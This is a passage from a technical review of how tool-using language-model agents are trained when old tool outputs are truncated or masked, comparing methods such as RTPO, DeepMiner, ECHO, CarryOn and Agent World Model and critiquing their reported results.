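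*RTPO*'s appendix also describes a variant in which the training program recomputes the old probability on the full history. The ratio then starts at 1, which looks correct, but the rollouts still came from the truncated context, and nothing corrects for the difference. A developer can detect either problem by logging each token's probability during the rollout and comparing it with the probability the training program computes before the update.

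The RTPO experiments tracked this comparison as an average ratio, which should be 1 when the contexts match. It stayed at 1.0 for RTPO. For GRPO, it rose from 0.89 to 0.97 over 30 steps on mathematics, but only from about 0.80 to 0.83 over 14 steps on search tasks. The rise suggests that the model learns to behave similarly in both contexts, so the mismatch shrinks during training but doesn't disappear.

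### RTPO changes more than the context

RTPO reuses each turn's rollout context in the update and also changes how it assigns reward to each turn. GRPO gives every turn in a rollout the same advantage, while RTPO works backwards from the last turn. At each turn, it restores the state just before the model acted, generates two new continuations from there with the latest weights, and compares their rewards.

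With Qwen3-8B, RTPO averaged 61.66 on eight mathematics and search benchmarks, compared with 57.68 for SeeUPO and 53.71 for GRPO. SeeUPO also updates turns in reverse order, but uses full histories. RTPO's reported 21.50% improvement over GRPO is the difference between their relative gains over the untuned model. The difference in average score is about 8 points.

In the control run with full-history rollouts, none of the methods had a context mismatch, but RTPO still beat SeeUPO by 2.8 points on four mathematics benchmarks. In the main experiment, its lead on the same benchmarks was 4.7 points. Credit assignment may therefore account for more than half of RTPO's lead on these tasks, though the comparison is rough because the control used a smaller model, Qwen3-4B.

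The main experiments are also only an analogy for missing tool outputs, because the chat template removed the model's earlier reasoning but left the outputs in place. Tasks lasted at most three turns in mathematics and six in search. *RTPO* argues that the mismatch does more damage over more turns, and cites its largest gain over GRPO in search, 11.5 points on the question-answering benchmark HotpotQA. But on 2Wiki, a similar benchmark with the same turn limit, the gain was only 2.5 points.

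Training with RTPO takes more compute than training with GRPO because of the extra continuations. In a simulated airline service desk, where the model has to query and change bookings, training Qwen3-1.7B took 21.48 GPU-hours with RTPO and 15.20 with GRPO. On only 20 held-out tasks, RTPO solved 17.5% at the first attempt and GRPO solved 11.25%. When RTPO was stopped at about the same number of GPU-hours as GRPO, it also solved 11.25% at the first attempt, but it solved 35% within four attempts, compared with 25% for GRPO.

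### Splitting one trajectory into several sequences

In *Beyond Turn Limits*, Tang, Xiang and colleagues (2025) apply matched truncation to tool outputs. They train DeepMiner, a web-search agent, with observation masking, which replaces old outputs with the placeholder "[Previous tool output skipped. Rerun tool if needed.]".

The masking has two parameters, the window size $W$ and the slide step $S$. The program hides $S$ outputs at once, then hides no more until the window is full again. Between two slides the context only grows, so one training sequence can cover every response in that stretch.

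Consider a trajectory with seven tool calls and a final answer, which makes eight responses, with $W = 3$ and $S = 2$. For $T$ calls, the number of sequences is

$$K = \left\lfloor \frac{T - W}{S} \right\rfloor + 1 = \left\lfloor \frac{7 - 3}{2} \right\rfloor + 1 = 3$$

| Sequence | Outputs replaced by the placeholder | Outputs shown in full | Responses trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | 1, 2, 3 | 1, 2, 3, 4 |
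| 2 | 1, 2 | 3, 4, 5 | 5, 6 |
| 3 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 5, 6, 7 | 7, 8 |

Sequences 2 and 3 also contain the earlier responses, but the loss mask excludes them, so each response enters the loss exactly once.

With the same settings, the refund program would hide outputs 1 and 2 as soon as output 4 arrived. The model would train on call 5 with a placeholder where the order ID had been. The placeholder's wording also encourages the model to repeat the lookup.

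The paper is inconsistent about whether output 1 is visible for response 4. According to the text, the window slides when the number of outputs reaches $W$, which here means after output 3. The program then hides every output before the boundary $b = \max(1, t - W + S)$, where $t$ is the number of the latest output. At $t = 3$ the boundary is 2, so output 1 is hidden before the model writes response 4. But the loss mask starts the second sequence at response $W + 2 = 5$, which leaves response 4 in the first sequence, with output 1 visible. If the window does slide after output 3, the model is trained on response 4 in the wrong context.

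In the table, the window slides one output later, when the number of outputs exceeds $W$. At $t = 4$ the boundary is 3, so the program hides two outputs, as $S = 2$ requires, and the mask is also consistent with this timing. The formula for $K$ still fails at some lengths. For example, it gives two sequences for six calls, but response 7 needs a third. Anyone who reimplements the method should compare each response's training context with the context logged during the rollout.

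Tang and colleagues used matched contexts in both stages of training. For SFT, stronger language models produced about 3,000 trajectories under the same sliding window, so they could not, for example, copy an ID from an output hidden from the student. For RL, the researchers had the model attempt each of about 4,000 questions eight times. They computed one advantage per trajectory and applied it to every sequence made from that trajectory.

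The team trained Qwen3-32B with a window of five and a slide step of three. On BrowseComp, a set of questions whose answers are hard to find on the web, the model scored 21.2% after SFT and 33.5% after RL. The best earlier open-source agent in their comparison scored 15.6%. The trained agent could make nearly 100 tool calls within a 32,000-token context, although the training rollouts stopped at 60 turns.

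These scores show that the procedure can train a capable agent, but the team did not train a second model on flattened trajectories for comparison. Part of the gain comes from new and harder training questions. The SFT model scored only 15.6% when trained on questions from HotpotQA instead. The window also helps without matched training. GPT-OSS-120B, which the team did not train, scored 33.3% with the window and 9.0% without it when the context was limited to 32,000 tokens.

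### The cost of separate contexts

Suppose a trajectory has 20 turns of 1,000 tokens each, counting the model's text and the tool output but not the instructions. The computation needed to train on it depends on how the program divides it. The last column gives the number of token pairs that the model compares through attention, the operation that lets each token draw on earlier ones. A sequence of $n$ tokens has about $n^2/2$ such pairs.

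| Training data | Tokens processed | Token pairs |
|---|---|---|
| One flattened sequence | 20,000 | 200 million |
| One sample per turn, three-turn window | 1,000 + 2,000 + 18 × 3,000 = 57,000 | 84 million |
| One sample per turn, full history | 1,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 20) = 210,000 | 1,435 million |

The three-turn window includes the current turn. Training with it processes almost three times as many tokens as flattened training but requires fewer than half as many attention comparisons. Attention takes a growing share of the compute as sequences get longer, so for long enough trajectories, matched training with a short window could use less total compute than flattened training.

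Most of the 210,000 tokens in the last row are redundant if the agent never removes anything, because the context at turn 5 is then the beginning of the context at turn 6. In an ordinary language model, each token draws only on earlier tokens, so adding text at the end doesn't change earlier computations. One pass over the whole sequence therefore gives the probability of each action in exactly the context the model had. In this case, flattened training already matches the deployment context, and it processes 20,000 tokens instead of 210,000.

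Agent Lightning makes one sample per turn by default, but it can merge the samples into one sequence if each turn's context begins with the exact tokens of the previous turn's context. The merge fails if the agent's program edits the history between turns.

When a placeholder replaces output 1, the text preceding every later token changes. The stored computation for the instructions, the customer's request and call 1 remains valid, but the model must reprocess everything after that point, even text that has not changed. A program that slides the window after every turn therefore needs a new sequence for every turn.

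This is why hiding several outputs at once saves computation. If each turn in the 20-turn trajectory has a 150-token response and an 850-token output, DeepMiner's method with a window of three and a slide step of two gives nine sequences totaling about 39,000 tokens, not counting the placeholders. That is about twice as many tokens as in the flattened trajectory. A larger slide step would produce fewer sequences but leave the model with fewer outputs just after each slide.

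*MemoryWalker*, from researchers at Alibaba, treats the same structure as a tree that branches each time the program removes something. It warns against training all actions on the final, compressed context because this leaks information from the future. For example, a summary near the start of that context may contain results the model didn't yet have when it took some of the actions. The paper proposes two exact solutions. One processes the branches separately and needs several backward passes (the steps that compute how to change the weights). The other packs all branches into one pass and uses an attention mask to limit each action to the text that was in its context, which requires custom GPU code.

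### Matching the exact tokens

Flattened training can fail to reproduce the original context even when the agent never truncates. The program converts the model's tokens into text to find tool calls. Many programs then store that text as a message and convert the whole list of messages back into tokens for training. These tokens can differ from the ones the model produced, because several token sequences can spell the same text. In an example from Agent Lightning, a model generates "HAVING" as the tokens "H" and "AVING", but the conversion back gives "HAV" and "ING", so the update uses tokens that the model never generated.

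Chat templates cause similar errors. A template may drop the token that ended the model's turn. If a response ends in an exclamation mark and the template adds two line breaks, the tokeniser may combine all three characters into one token. No loss mask can label that token correctly, because it contains text from both the model and the template.

Hugging Face's *Agentic RL* (2026) recommends a method called token-in, token-out. The program keeps the model's tokens in a running list and never regenerates them from text. It converts them into text only to find and run tool calls. When a tool returns a result, the program converts only that result into tokens and adds them to the list. The loss mask is easy to build because the program can record each token's origin when adding it.

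The tokens for a tool result include markers from the chat template. To find these tokens, the program renders a short dummy conversation with and without a tool message and takes the difference. This works only if adding a tool message leaves the earlier tokens unchanged. Hugging Face checked 19 template families, and all but Qwen3 met this condition. Qwen3's template inserts an empty reasoning block in the last assistant turn and removes it once a tool result follows. Changing one line of the template fixes this.

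A running list of tokens can't represent a truncated history, because tokens that were in the context at one turn are missing at the next. Hugging Face concludes that rewriting history leaves the RL objective undefined, since the model never generated the edited prompt as part of one sequence. This is true of a single joined sequence but not of separate ones, because the importance ratio needs only the probability of a response given its prompt, wherever the prompt came from. A program that stores the exact tokens of every edited prompt, as RTPO does, can truncate history and still follow the token-in, token-out rule, but it has to process the additional sequences.

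Hugging Face's own workaround keeps one sequence, treats everything up to the last edit as a fixed prompt, and trains only on what the model wrote afterwards. This can leave a few hundred trainable tokens out of tens of thousands. In the seven-call example, the model would train only on responses 7 and 8. The loss would also exclude the steps where the model can prepare for truncation. In the refund example, the model can write down the order ID before output 1 disappears, but that note would get no training because it comes before the edit.

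### Learning what to keep

A fixed window removes the order ID because it is old, even if the model still needs it. Another option is to train a model to select what to keep. *ECHO* (Xie, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) trains the acting model itself to do this. *CarryOn* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) and *Learning Agent-Compatible Context Management for Long-Horizon Tasks* (Yi, Lei and colleagues, 2026) leave the acting model's weights unchanged and train a smaller model to prepare its context.

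| | What the acting model reads | What makes the choice | Training required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xie and colleagues | Notes on the latest three turns and up to eight older ones, plus all text since the last selection | The acting model | RL on the acting model |
| Li and colleagues | The latest step, fragments of older outputs in their original wording, and a short progress note | A selector with 0.6 billion parameters | 0.6 to 4.9 hours on one H100 GPU per benchmark |
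| Yi and colleagues | An edited history in which any message may be rewritten, merged or deleted | A manager with 4 billion parameters | A short SFT stage, then RL, for each acting model |

In ECHO, the acting model writes a short note after every tool call, labelled with the turn number. When the context reaches its limit of 32,000 tokens, the model lists the older turns to keep, and the program rebuilds the context from the notes for those turns. Training uses these rebuilt contexts, so it matches deployment. The model is also trained on the notes it writes and the turns it selects. In the refund example, training on a rollout that succeeded because a note contained the order ID would make the model more likely to write such notes.

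Xie and colleagues trained Qwen3-32B-Instruct on BrowseComp-Plus, a version of BrowseComp with a fixed collection of documents. They compared ECHO with ordinary GRPO and with SUPO. In SUPO, the model replaces older history with a running summary, and RL also trains the model to write these summaries.

| | Accuracy | Turns per rollout |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 28.9% | not given |
| SUPO | 36.1% | 62.5 |
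| ECHO | 43.4% | 45.3 |

The GRPO agent had to finish within one 32,000-token context, while the SUPO and ECHO agents could rebuild theirs up to five times and so use up to 192,000 tokens in total. SUPO is therefore the fairer comparison for ECHO, but the two differ in credit assignment as well as memory. ECHO rewards only successful rollouts, and within them it credits only the final stretch, the turns whose notes the model kept, those notes, and the selections. On a set of other benchmarks, ECHO averaged 40.2% and SUPO 34.8%, but ECHO averaged 35.6% when it spread credit over the whole rollout in the usual way. Most of its advantage over summaries on these benchmarks therefore depends on the credit rule.

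Writing a note after every turn made ECHO slower early in training. Later, ECHO became faster than SUPO, whose rollouts kept growing until tool calls took up most of the time.

CarryOn keeps the original wording of old outputs, so an order ID it selects can't get lost in a summary. The program splits each output into fragments, such as individual records, and the selector scores them against the task and the latest output. It fills about 16,000 characters with the highest-scoring fragments and adds others it predicts the model will need for its next action. Fragments it leaves out remain in storage and can return later, which happened in 40.2% of runs.

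Li and colleagues trained the selector on successful trajectories, labeled to show which earlier steps the later actions drew on. They tested it with three acting models on AppWorld, which simulates everyday apps, and on benchmarks for office work and telecom support. On average, the agents solved 75.7% of tasks with the selector, 13.3 percentage points more than with the full history. Between 31% and 49% of the selected fragments, depending on the benchmark, were at least ten steps old, so a window of a few turns would have removed them.

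Removing parts of the system shows that learned selection contributed less than these results suggest. On AppWorld with Claude Sonnet 5, the agent solved 43.5% of tasks with the full history and 79.8% with CarryOn. When the program kept the most recent fragments instead of the selector's choices, the agent still solved 76.2%, or six fewer of the 168 tasks. Li and colleagues ran each configuration once, so that difference could easily be chance. Without the progress note, which the acting model updates at every step, the agent solved 66.1%.

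The selector has its own train-test mismatch, because it learns to rank whole steps but ranks fragments in deployment. A variant trained on fragments solved only 73.2% of tasks. That variant also used different labels, based only on whether later tool calls reused values, so the result doesn't show that training on fragments was harmful. Label quality may have mattered more.

Yi and colleagues train a manager that edits the history after every step. Its reward depends mainly on whether the acting model reaches the right answer. They also penalize the manager when the acting model makes the same tool call twice in a row, which they treat as a sign that the manager removed something useful. In the refund example, the penalty would apply if deleting the order ID made the model immediately repeat the lookup, but not if the model invented an ID instead.

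Across four acting models on BrowseComp-Plus, average accuracy rose from 24.17% with no context management to 33.60% with a trained manager. An untrained manager did worse than no management, at 22.01%, so being able to edit the history is not enough without training. A manager that could only summarise reached 29.39% with the same training. The gains varied widely across models. Kimi-K2-Instruct rose from 18.56% to 36.20%, but GLM-4.5-Air only from 32.56% to 35.33%.

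The managers also learned to keep more of the original text for models that already did well with the full history, and to compress more for weaker ones. A trained manager transferred best to models similar in ability to the one it was trained with. A developer who replaces the acting model with a much stronger one may therefore need to retrain the manager, even if the tools and tasks stay the same.

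## Is it better to train on truncated or on full histories?

The answer seems to depend on which kind of history the model will have in deployment. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) ran the clearest direct test in *Infinity Synthetic Environments for Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, which introduced Agent World Model. They trained one model by RL on truncated histories and another on full histories, then tested each model both ways. On a customer-service benchmark, the model trained on truncated histories succeeded in 22.57% of attempts when its history was truncated, but in only 9.35% when it had the full history. The model trained on full histories succeeded in about 16% either way, but it had also scored about 16% before any training, so its steady score may reflect a lack of improvement rather than robustness.

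Other studies either compare training with and without truncation but don't swap the test conditions, or swap something other than tool outputs. They help explain the result more than they confirm it.

### A crossed experiment with a three-turn window

Agent World Model is a set of 1,000 simulated applications, such as shops and booking systems. A language model wrote their code, and each has its own database and an average of 35 tools. Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3 models on 3,315 tasks from 526 of these applications, and used the 4-billion-parameter model for the crossed experiment. The model attempted each task 16 times, with up to 20 turns per attempt. It received a reward of 1 for completing the task, 0.1 for completing part of it and 0 for failing. A malformed tool call ended the attempt with a reward of −1.

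The training objective is GRPO with a truncated context to the right of the bar:

$$J(\theta) = \frac{1}{G}\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{i=1}^{G}\sum_{t=1}^{T_i} A_i \log \pi_\theta\big(a_{i,t} \mid \phi(h_{i,t})\big)\Big]$$

Here $G$ is the number of attempts at the task, $A_i$ is the advantage of attempt $i$, $T_i$ is its number of turns, and $\phi(h_{i,t})$ is the truncated history at turn $t$. Training maximises this expression, using one training sample per turn.

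The truncated history contains the instructions, the first user message, the first exchange (in which the model asks for a list of the available tools) and the last three turns. Truncation removes everything else, including the model's own calls and reasoning. In the refund example, the order ID would be gone by call 5 unless the model kept copying it into new turns.

This window always keeps the first exchange, so it removes nothing until the sixth turn. Claude Sonnet 4.5 took a median of six steps on these tasks and a mean of 8.5. If Qwen3 took about as many steps, the window removed at most one turn in half of its attempts. The two training conditions may therefore have differed less than their names suggest.

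Wang and colleagues tested the models on three benchmarks outside the training set. BFCLv3 tests function calling, τ²-bench simulates customer service for an airline, a shop and a telecom company, and MCP-Universe uses real tool servers. All scores are percentages.

| Training history | Test history | BFCLv3 | τ²-bench, per attempt | τ²-bench, within four attempts | MCP-Universe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
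| Truncated | Truncated | 64.50 | 22.57 | 43.89 | 6.70 |
| Truncated | Full | 61.85 | 9.35 | 15.11 | 5.03 |
| Full | Full | 55.35 | 15.92 | 36.33 | 6.15 |
| Full | Truncated | 56.80 | 16.10 | 33.09 | 6.15 |
| Base model, no RL | Not stated | 54.92 | 15.83 | 34.89 | 6.15 |

On τ²-bench, the better choice depends on whether the deployment truncates the history. Training on truncated histories scores 6.47 points higher than training on full histories if it does, but 6.57 points lower if it keeps the full history. On BFCLv3, training on truncated histories scores higher in both cases. On MCP-Universe, each model solved between 9 and 12 of the 179 tasks, which is too few to separate the models.

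Even the matched condition was sometimes inexact, because on tasks with long contexts Wang and colleagues widened the window from three turns in training to ten at test time.

### Did full-history training make the model robust?

Wang and colleagues describe the model trained on full histories as relatively insensitive to the mismatch. It did slightly better on truncated histories, which they say is consistent with truncation removing irrelevant turns that would otherwise interfere.

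That improvement is too small to interpret. The τ²-bench percentages are consistent with 278 tasks attempted four times each, or 1,112 attempts. On that count, the rise from 15.92% to 16.10% is two extra successes. The number of tasks the model solved at least once in four attempts fell from 101 to 92.

A simpler explanation for the stable scores is that full-history training changed very little. The base model succeeded in 176 of the 1,112 attempts and the full-history model in 177. Their MCP-Universe scores were identical, and the gain on BFCLv3 was 0.43 points. If training barely changed the model, the stability comes from Qwen3 rather than from full-history training. Running the base model with and without the window would settle this. A score near 16% in both cases would mean that the model was already insensitive to truncation before training.

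The BFCLv3 results suggest that truncated training mostly taught skills that need little history, and that full-history training achieved so little because it failed to teach even those. The truncation-trained model gained most in two categories that consist mainly of single-turn requests, rising from 61.44% to 78.60% and from 63.95% to 76.91%. In the multi-turn category, it slipped from 39.38% to 37.99%. Interference from old tool outputs could also be part of the reason full-history training achieved so little.

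The two runs may have differed in more than what the model read. Splitting an attempt into one sample per turn changes how the training program groups and weights the data. Training also capped the context at 32,000 tokens, which long attempts with full histories may have reached. The description of the full-history variant is also unclear about whether the model had full histories while it generated its attempts or only during the update. If it had them only during the update, the distorted ratios that *RTPO* describes could have weakened the training.

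The same training pipeline can also fail for reasons unrelated to history. The reward normally came from a language-model judge that could consult a code-based check of the database. When Wang and colleagues used only the judge, the 4-billion-parameter model scored 15.65% on τ²-bench, and when they used only the code-based check, it scored 14.93%. Both scores are slightly below the base model's. Ending near the base model's score is therefore not unusual here, and Wang and colleagues don't report how much scores vary across repeated training runs. The 6.47-point advantage of truncated training could partly reflect chance variation between runs.

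### Why did the truncation-trained model do worse with more history?

The fall from 22.57% to 9.35% (from 251 to 104 successes in 1,112 attempts) is stronger evidence, because it compares the same weights under two test conditions. The number of tasks the model solved within four attempts also fell, from 122 to 42 out of 278. Chance in the evaluation can't plausibly explain a difference of that size, though another training run might produce a larger or smaller one.

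When tested with full histories, the model trained on truncated ones also did much worse than the base model, which had 176 successes. If the base model was tested with full histories too, truncated training damaged an ability Qwen3 already had.

It is unclear which ability training on truncated histories damaged, because success rates don't measure reliance on earlier tool outputs. A model that had only learned to repeat lookups would waste some calls when given the full history again, but it should still solve most of the same tasks. The success rate fell much more than this would predict, and there are at least three possible explanations.

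One possible explanation is length. During training, the model never acted on more than four earlier exchanges plus the instructions, so a long conversation would be unlike anything in its RL data. The small loss of 2.65 points on BFCLv3 fits this explanation, since many BFCLv3 tasks end before the window would remove anything.

Another possibility is that the model stopped using older outputs. It would then invent an order ID or search for it again even though the ID was still in its context. A third possibility is that the model relies on old outputs too readily. Almost every result visible in its training contexts was recent, so it had little need to check whether a later action had made one obsolete. A full customer-service history contains many obsolete results, such as the status of an order before the agent cancelled it.

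A follow-up experiment could separate these explanations. It could test the effect of length by adding irrelevant turns while keeping the needed output among the latest three. It could test whether the model relies on an early output by changing the order ID there and recording which ID the model then uses. Placing an outdated status before a current one would show whether the model uses the newer one. Running the same tests on the base model and the full-history model would show what truncated training changed.

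### A search agent that keeps its reasoning

In *LEXIHORIZON*, Nong, Wen and Liu (2026) report a similar advantage for truncated training, using a larger model and removing less of the history. They trained Qwen3.5-9B by RL to answer questions through live web searches. Observation masking limited the context to a window of five tool outputs but kept all the reasoning and tool calls. As Tang and colleagues did with DeepMiner, they used the same windowed context for the updates as for the rollouts.

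They compared this agent, LexiHorizon-9B, with one that kept every output, and gave both a budget of 128,000 tokens. A third agent used the window with half that budget.

| Agent | XBench | WebWalkerQA | BrowseComp-ZH | Valid answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, no RL | 51.1% | 32.0% | 36.4% | 87.60% |
| RL without the window, 128K | 49.6% | 30.0% | 31.6% | 96.00% |
| RL with the window, 128K | 59.8% | 35.9% | 38.5% | 99.88% |
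| RL with the window, 64K | 22.8% | 15.6% | 12.8% | 66.97% |

The agent trained with the window scored 5.9 to 10.2 points higher than the agent trained on full histories, but the full-history agent scored below the base model on all three benchmarks. On BrowseComp-ZH, a Chinese web-search benchmark, much of the 6.9-point gap between the agents came from this decline. The agent trained with the window gained 2.1 points over the base model, while the full-history agent lost 4.8.

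The window also seems to have helped during training. The average reward on the model's own attempts rose steadily with it but stayed roughly flat without it. Nong and colleagues attribute the difference to interference from accumulated search results, which often overlap or have little to do with the question. This is plausible for web search, where one page can add thousands of tokens, but it may not apply to short database results such as the shop's order record.

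Nong and colleagues tested each agent only with the type of history it was trained on, windowed or full. The accuracy gap therefore reflects both what each agent learned and how helpful its context was during the test. If the full-history agent had done better with a window at test time, some of the gap would have come from the test context alone. Testing LexiHorizon-9B, the window-trained agent, on full histories would show whether it breaks down when the old outputs are restored, as the truncation-trained Agent World Model agent does.

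The collapse with a 64,000-token budget is also hard to reconcile with the paper's reported context lengths. With the window, 95% of LexiHorizon-9B's final contexts were shorter than about 28,300 tokens, less than half of that budget. Perhaps the budget also counts outputs that the window has hidden. The window cut the active context by 79.1% overall, so complete histories would be about five times as long and could easily exceed 64,000 tokens. In that case, using a window would not prevent a tight limit on the whole trajectory from harming training.

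### More searches, and what happened to the evidence

LexiHorizon-9B made an average of 54.9 tool calls per question, compared with 29.5 for the agent without the window. The reward included a small bonus for tool calls in attempts whose answers earned credit, but the bonus stopped growing at 30 calls, so it did not directly reward going from 30 calls to 55.

Nong and colleagues interpret the extra calls as deeper searching. Lack of context space probably did limit the other agent's searching in its longest attempts, since 5% of its final contexts exceeded 120,800 tokens. But LexiHorizon-9B may also have repeated searches whose results were no longer in its context, which RL under truncation would be expected to reward. Counting its repeated queries would help distinguish new searches from replacements for lost results.

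To find out whether truncation removed useful evidence, Nong and colleagues audited test trajectories in which the window had removed at least one output. They searched the removed outputs for the correct answer or another name for it. A language-model judge then checked whether the passage supported the answer, and whether the agent had recorded that evidence in its reasoning before the output was removed.

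The search found valid evidence in the removed outputs of 55 trajectories. The reasoning had preserved this evidence in 44 of them, and all 11 failures were among the 32 trajectories with more than 40 calls. If failures were equally likely in every trajectory, the chance of this pattern would be about one in 900, so the link with length is probably real. Trajectories this long aren't rare, since the average agent run had almost 55 calls.

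The audit supports one of the predictions about RL under truncation, that a model can cope by writing down what it needs. To show that training created this habit, Nong and colleagues would also have to audit the reasoning of the base model and of the agent trained without the window. The agent's notes must be brief, because LexiHorizon-9B generated an average of 6,124 tokens per trajectory, or about 110 per call if that figure and the average number of calls come from the same runs.

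Searching for the final answer also misses facts that the agent needs along the way. In the refund example, the answer might be "refund issued", but the agent has to preserve the order ID, and this kind of audit would overlook its loss. The audit also doesn't report how many of the 11 failures led to wrong answers, so it measures whether evidence survived but not whether the agent relied on it.

Another experiment changed the history rule between training and testing. During training, the program discarded the attempt and restarted from the question whenever the agent's own text reached 32,768 tokens, up to three times. The researchers turned these resets off at test time, but the agent trained with them still produced fewer extremely long responses, so the resets had changed its behaviour and not only shortened its transcripts. Compared with an agent trained without resets, its accuracy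 was 1.9 points higher on BrowseComp-ZH, the same on WebWalkerQA and 2.3 points lower on XBench. This mismatch therefore did little harm, perhaps because resets affected only the longest attempts.

*Agent-R1* (2025), a framework for training agents with RL, offers weaker support for windows. It compared full histories, a sliding window and summaries using the same GRPO set-up on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The sliding window did best, but these problems rarely require a fact from many tool calls earlier, and each model was again trained and tested with its own context rule.

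### Does the result carry over to supervised fine-tuning?

Wang et al. and Nong et al. both used RL, which, unlike SFT on recorded trajectories, lets the model discover ways to cope with missing outputs. Developers have made opposite choices about truncation. *KnowCoder-A1* (2025) trains an agent to answer questions from structured databases of facts. It uses complete trajectories and argues that a limited window could sever long-term dependencies. *KLong* (2026) trains an agent for very long research tasks and splits trajectories that exceed the model's limit. Each piece keeps the opening, in which the agent reads a research paper, followed by a truncated later history that overlaps with the previous piece.

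Keeping the opening of the history preserves facts that the developer knows in advance will matter. It would keep the order ID in the refund example, where the lookup comes first, but not an ID that the agent finds halfway through a longer conversation.

The closest crossed comparison with SFT varies whether the model sees its earlier reasoning, rather than its earlier tool outputs. *UI-Mate* (2026), from a team at Tencent, trains agents to operate a computer from screenshots. Giving models trained without their earlier reasoning access to it at test time raised the score of an SFT model by 3.43 percentage points and that of an RL model by 2.27 points. These models were trained on less history and did better with more at test time, the reverse of what happened on τ²-bench.

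The added material may explain the difference. Earlier reasoning is a running account of the task in the model's own words, while the full histories in Agent World Model also restored old tool outputs, some of them obsolete. The tasks and models also differ, so the two results don't contradict each other. They show that a mismatch can help or hurt, depending on what the longer history adds.

Also including earlier reasoning in SFT added about 2.85 more points on long tasks that span several applications, but gains on shorter tasks were negligible. Matched training therefore helped most where the agent had to carry names and records from one application to another. *UI-Mate* reports scores for every combination except training with earlier reasoning and testing without it.

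In RL, the same addition lowered the final scores. With its earlier reasoning in the context, the model became more confident and its attempts became less varied, which weakens the training signal for GRPO. RL with longer histories also went badly in LexiHorizon, where the reward stayed flat, and in Agent World Model, where the gains were negligible. Some of the advantage of truncated training may therefore come from easier optimisation and have little to do with which outputs the model learns to use.

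*CUA-Lite* (2026) also fine-tuned a computer-use agent, Qwen3.5-4B, on recorded trajectories, and varied how many screenshots stayed in the context. With one screenshot, fine-tuning raised the desktop score from 27.1% to 44.8%. Keeping only the latest screenshot worked about as well as keeping the latest four, both before and after fine-tuning. A current screenshot usually shows the result of earlier actions, and the agent also kept its full text history, so the older images added little information. An order ID from an old database lookup may not appear anywhere else in the context.

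A crossed experiment on Python variables comes closer to the order-ID problem, but it removes stored program state and leaves the message history alone.

### Robots that learn to need their history

Robotics offers a cleaner comparison for imitation learning, which includes SFT. *WorldToken* (2026) trained policies to copy recorded demonstrations in RoboCasa, a simulation of household kitchen tasks. Success rates fell when the history of policies trained on long contexts was cut. New policies trained on short contexts from the beginning recovered much of the loss.

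| Observations in the context, in training and at test | Success rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 47.22% |
| 2 | 47.70% |
| 5 | 50.74% |
| 10 | 48.25% |

With only two training runs per setting, the differences between these rates could be chance. A policy that only ever had one observation in its context did almost as well as one that had ten. These tasks therefore hardly required the longer history, even though the long-context policies had come to depend on it.

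A tool-using model could acquire the same unnecessary dependence. Suppose its reasoning always repeats the order ID from a tool output. A model trained on full histories might still copy the ID from the original output, because both sources are available and the loss is the same for either. Removing the output would then cause errors, even though the ID is still in the reasoning. A model trained with old outputs hidden would have had to get the ID from its reasoning.

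*WorldToken* also suggests that prediction error is a poor guide to the best window. The error in predicting the demonstrator's actions fell as the context grew, but the success rate was highest with five observations. The errors were measured on slightly different test samples at each length, so they aren't strictly comparable. Still, a developer who picks an SFT window by validation loss alone might choose one longer than the agent needs, and train the agent to depend on history it won't have in deployment.

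### Training on several history lengths

Developers don't always know how their users will truncate the history, and they may change the truncation rule themselves after training. A model trained on several history lengths might cope better with these differences than one trained on a single length. *Training and Evaluating Diffusion Policies with Long Context Lengths* (2026) tested this idea on robots. When the researchers halved the number of demonstrations, long-context policies did worse than short-context ones, probably because they overfitted. Training one policy on a changing mixture of lengths brought long-context performance up to that of the best short-context policy.

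This experiment aimed to make long contexts work when data is scarce, not to prepare a policy for truncation after training. But the method would be easy to adapt to tool-using models. Training could use a three-turn window for some samples, a ten-turn window for others, and the full history for the rest. For SFT, the samples with hidden outputs would still need demonstrations that the truncated context can justify, or they would teach the model to guess.

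*HiconAgent* (2025) uses RL to train agents to operate graphical interfaces. It samples attempts with different history lengths but computes the update only with a two-step history, the length it uses in deployment. The update therefore matches deployment, but it doesn't match the rollout when the model generated the attempt with a longer history, which can distort the ratio of new to old probabilities.

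Sampling all lengths equally often also had a drawback. As training went on, attempts with short histories received less and less reward relative to attempts with long ones, which *HiconAgent* attributes to deteriorating responses from short histories. A developer who trains on mixed lengths should therefore test each length separately, because a rising average score can hide a decline at the length used in deployment.

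## What happens when deployment removes state the model learned to reuse?

Some agents call their tools by writing short Python programs. They can store a tool output in a variable and use it several steps later without reading it again. If deployment erases the variables between steps, an agent that learned to rely on them has to recreate them.

May, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Agents Across Runtime Contracts*, trained agents with and without persistent variables and tested each agent both ways. On their main task, removing the variables lowered the score of the agent that had learned to reuse them by about a fifth when it could make 80 tool calls per step, and by about nine-tenths when it could make only 25.

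This experiment removes program variables but leaves everything the agent had written or read in its context, so it is an analogy to history truncation rather than a direct test of it. Like the Agent World Model experiment, it tests each training condition under each deployment condition, and it also records what the agents did when they failed.

### A second place to keep tool outputs

In the refund example, such an agent could run `order = find_order(email)` in its first turn and `refund(order["id"])` in its fifth. Only what its programs print or return enters the model's context. If the first program doesn't print the order, the ID 7F-20931 exists only in the Python interpreter that runs the code.

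May and colleagues call the rule for these variables a runtime contract. Under a persistent contract, variables carry over from one turn to the next, while under a stateless contract, every turn starts without any. The task itself doesn't reset in either case, so a refund the agent issued stays issued.

Both persistent and non-persistent environments are used in practice. *I-PTC* (2026) describes a persistent design, but reports that the standard tool for this kind of programming starts a fresh environment for every program. *CaveAgent* (2026), which also describes a persistent design, acknowledges that a lasting interpreter uses memory and delays the start of each session. Developers therefore have a reason to deploy without persistence, even if the training data came from a system that had it.

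A missing variable is usually easier to notice than a missing tool output. Python raises an error when a program uses a variable that doesn't exist, whereas a model that can no longer see an order ID can make up a plausible one. But lost program state can also go unnoticed. *Linglong Agent Service* (2026) tested an agent that ran each step as a separate command. The agent failed all four trials of every task whose state was held inside a running process, such as a debugger session, but passed every task whose state it could keep elsewhere, such as in a file or database. It saved a file in the wrong folder in one failed task and wrote an empty file in another, and no tool reported an error in either.

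### Choosing items the agent can't see

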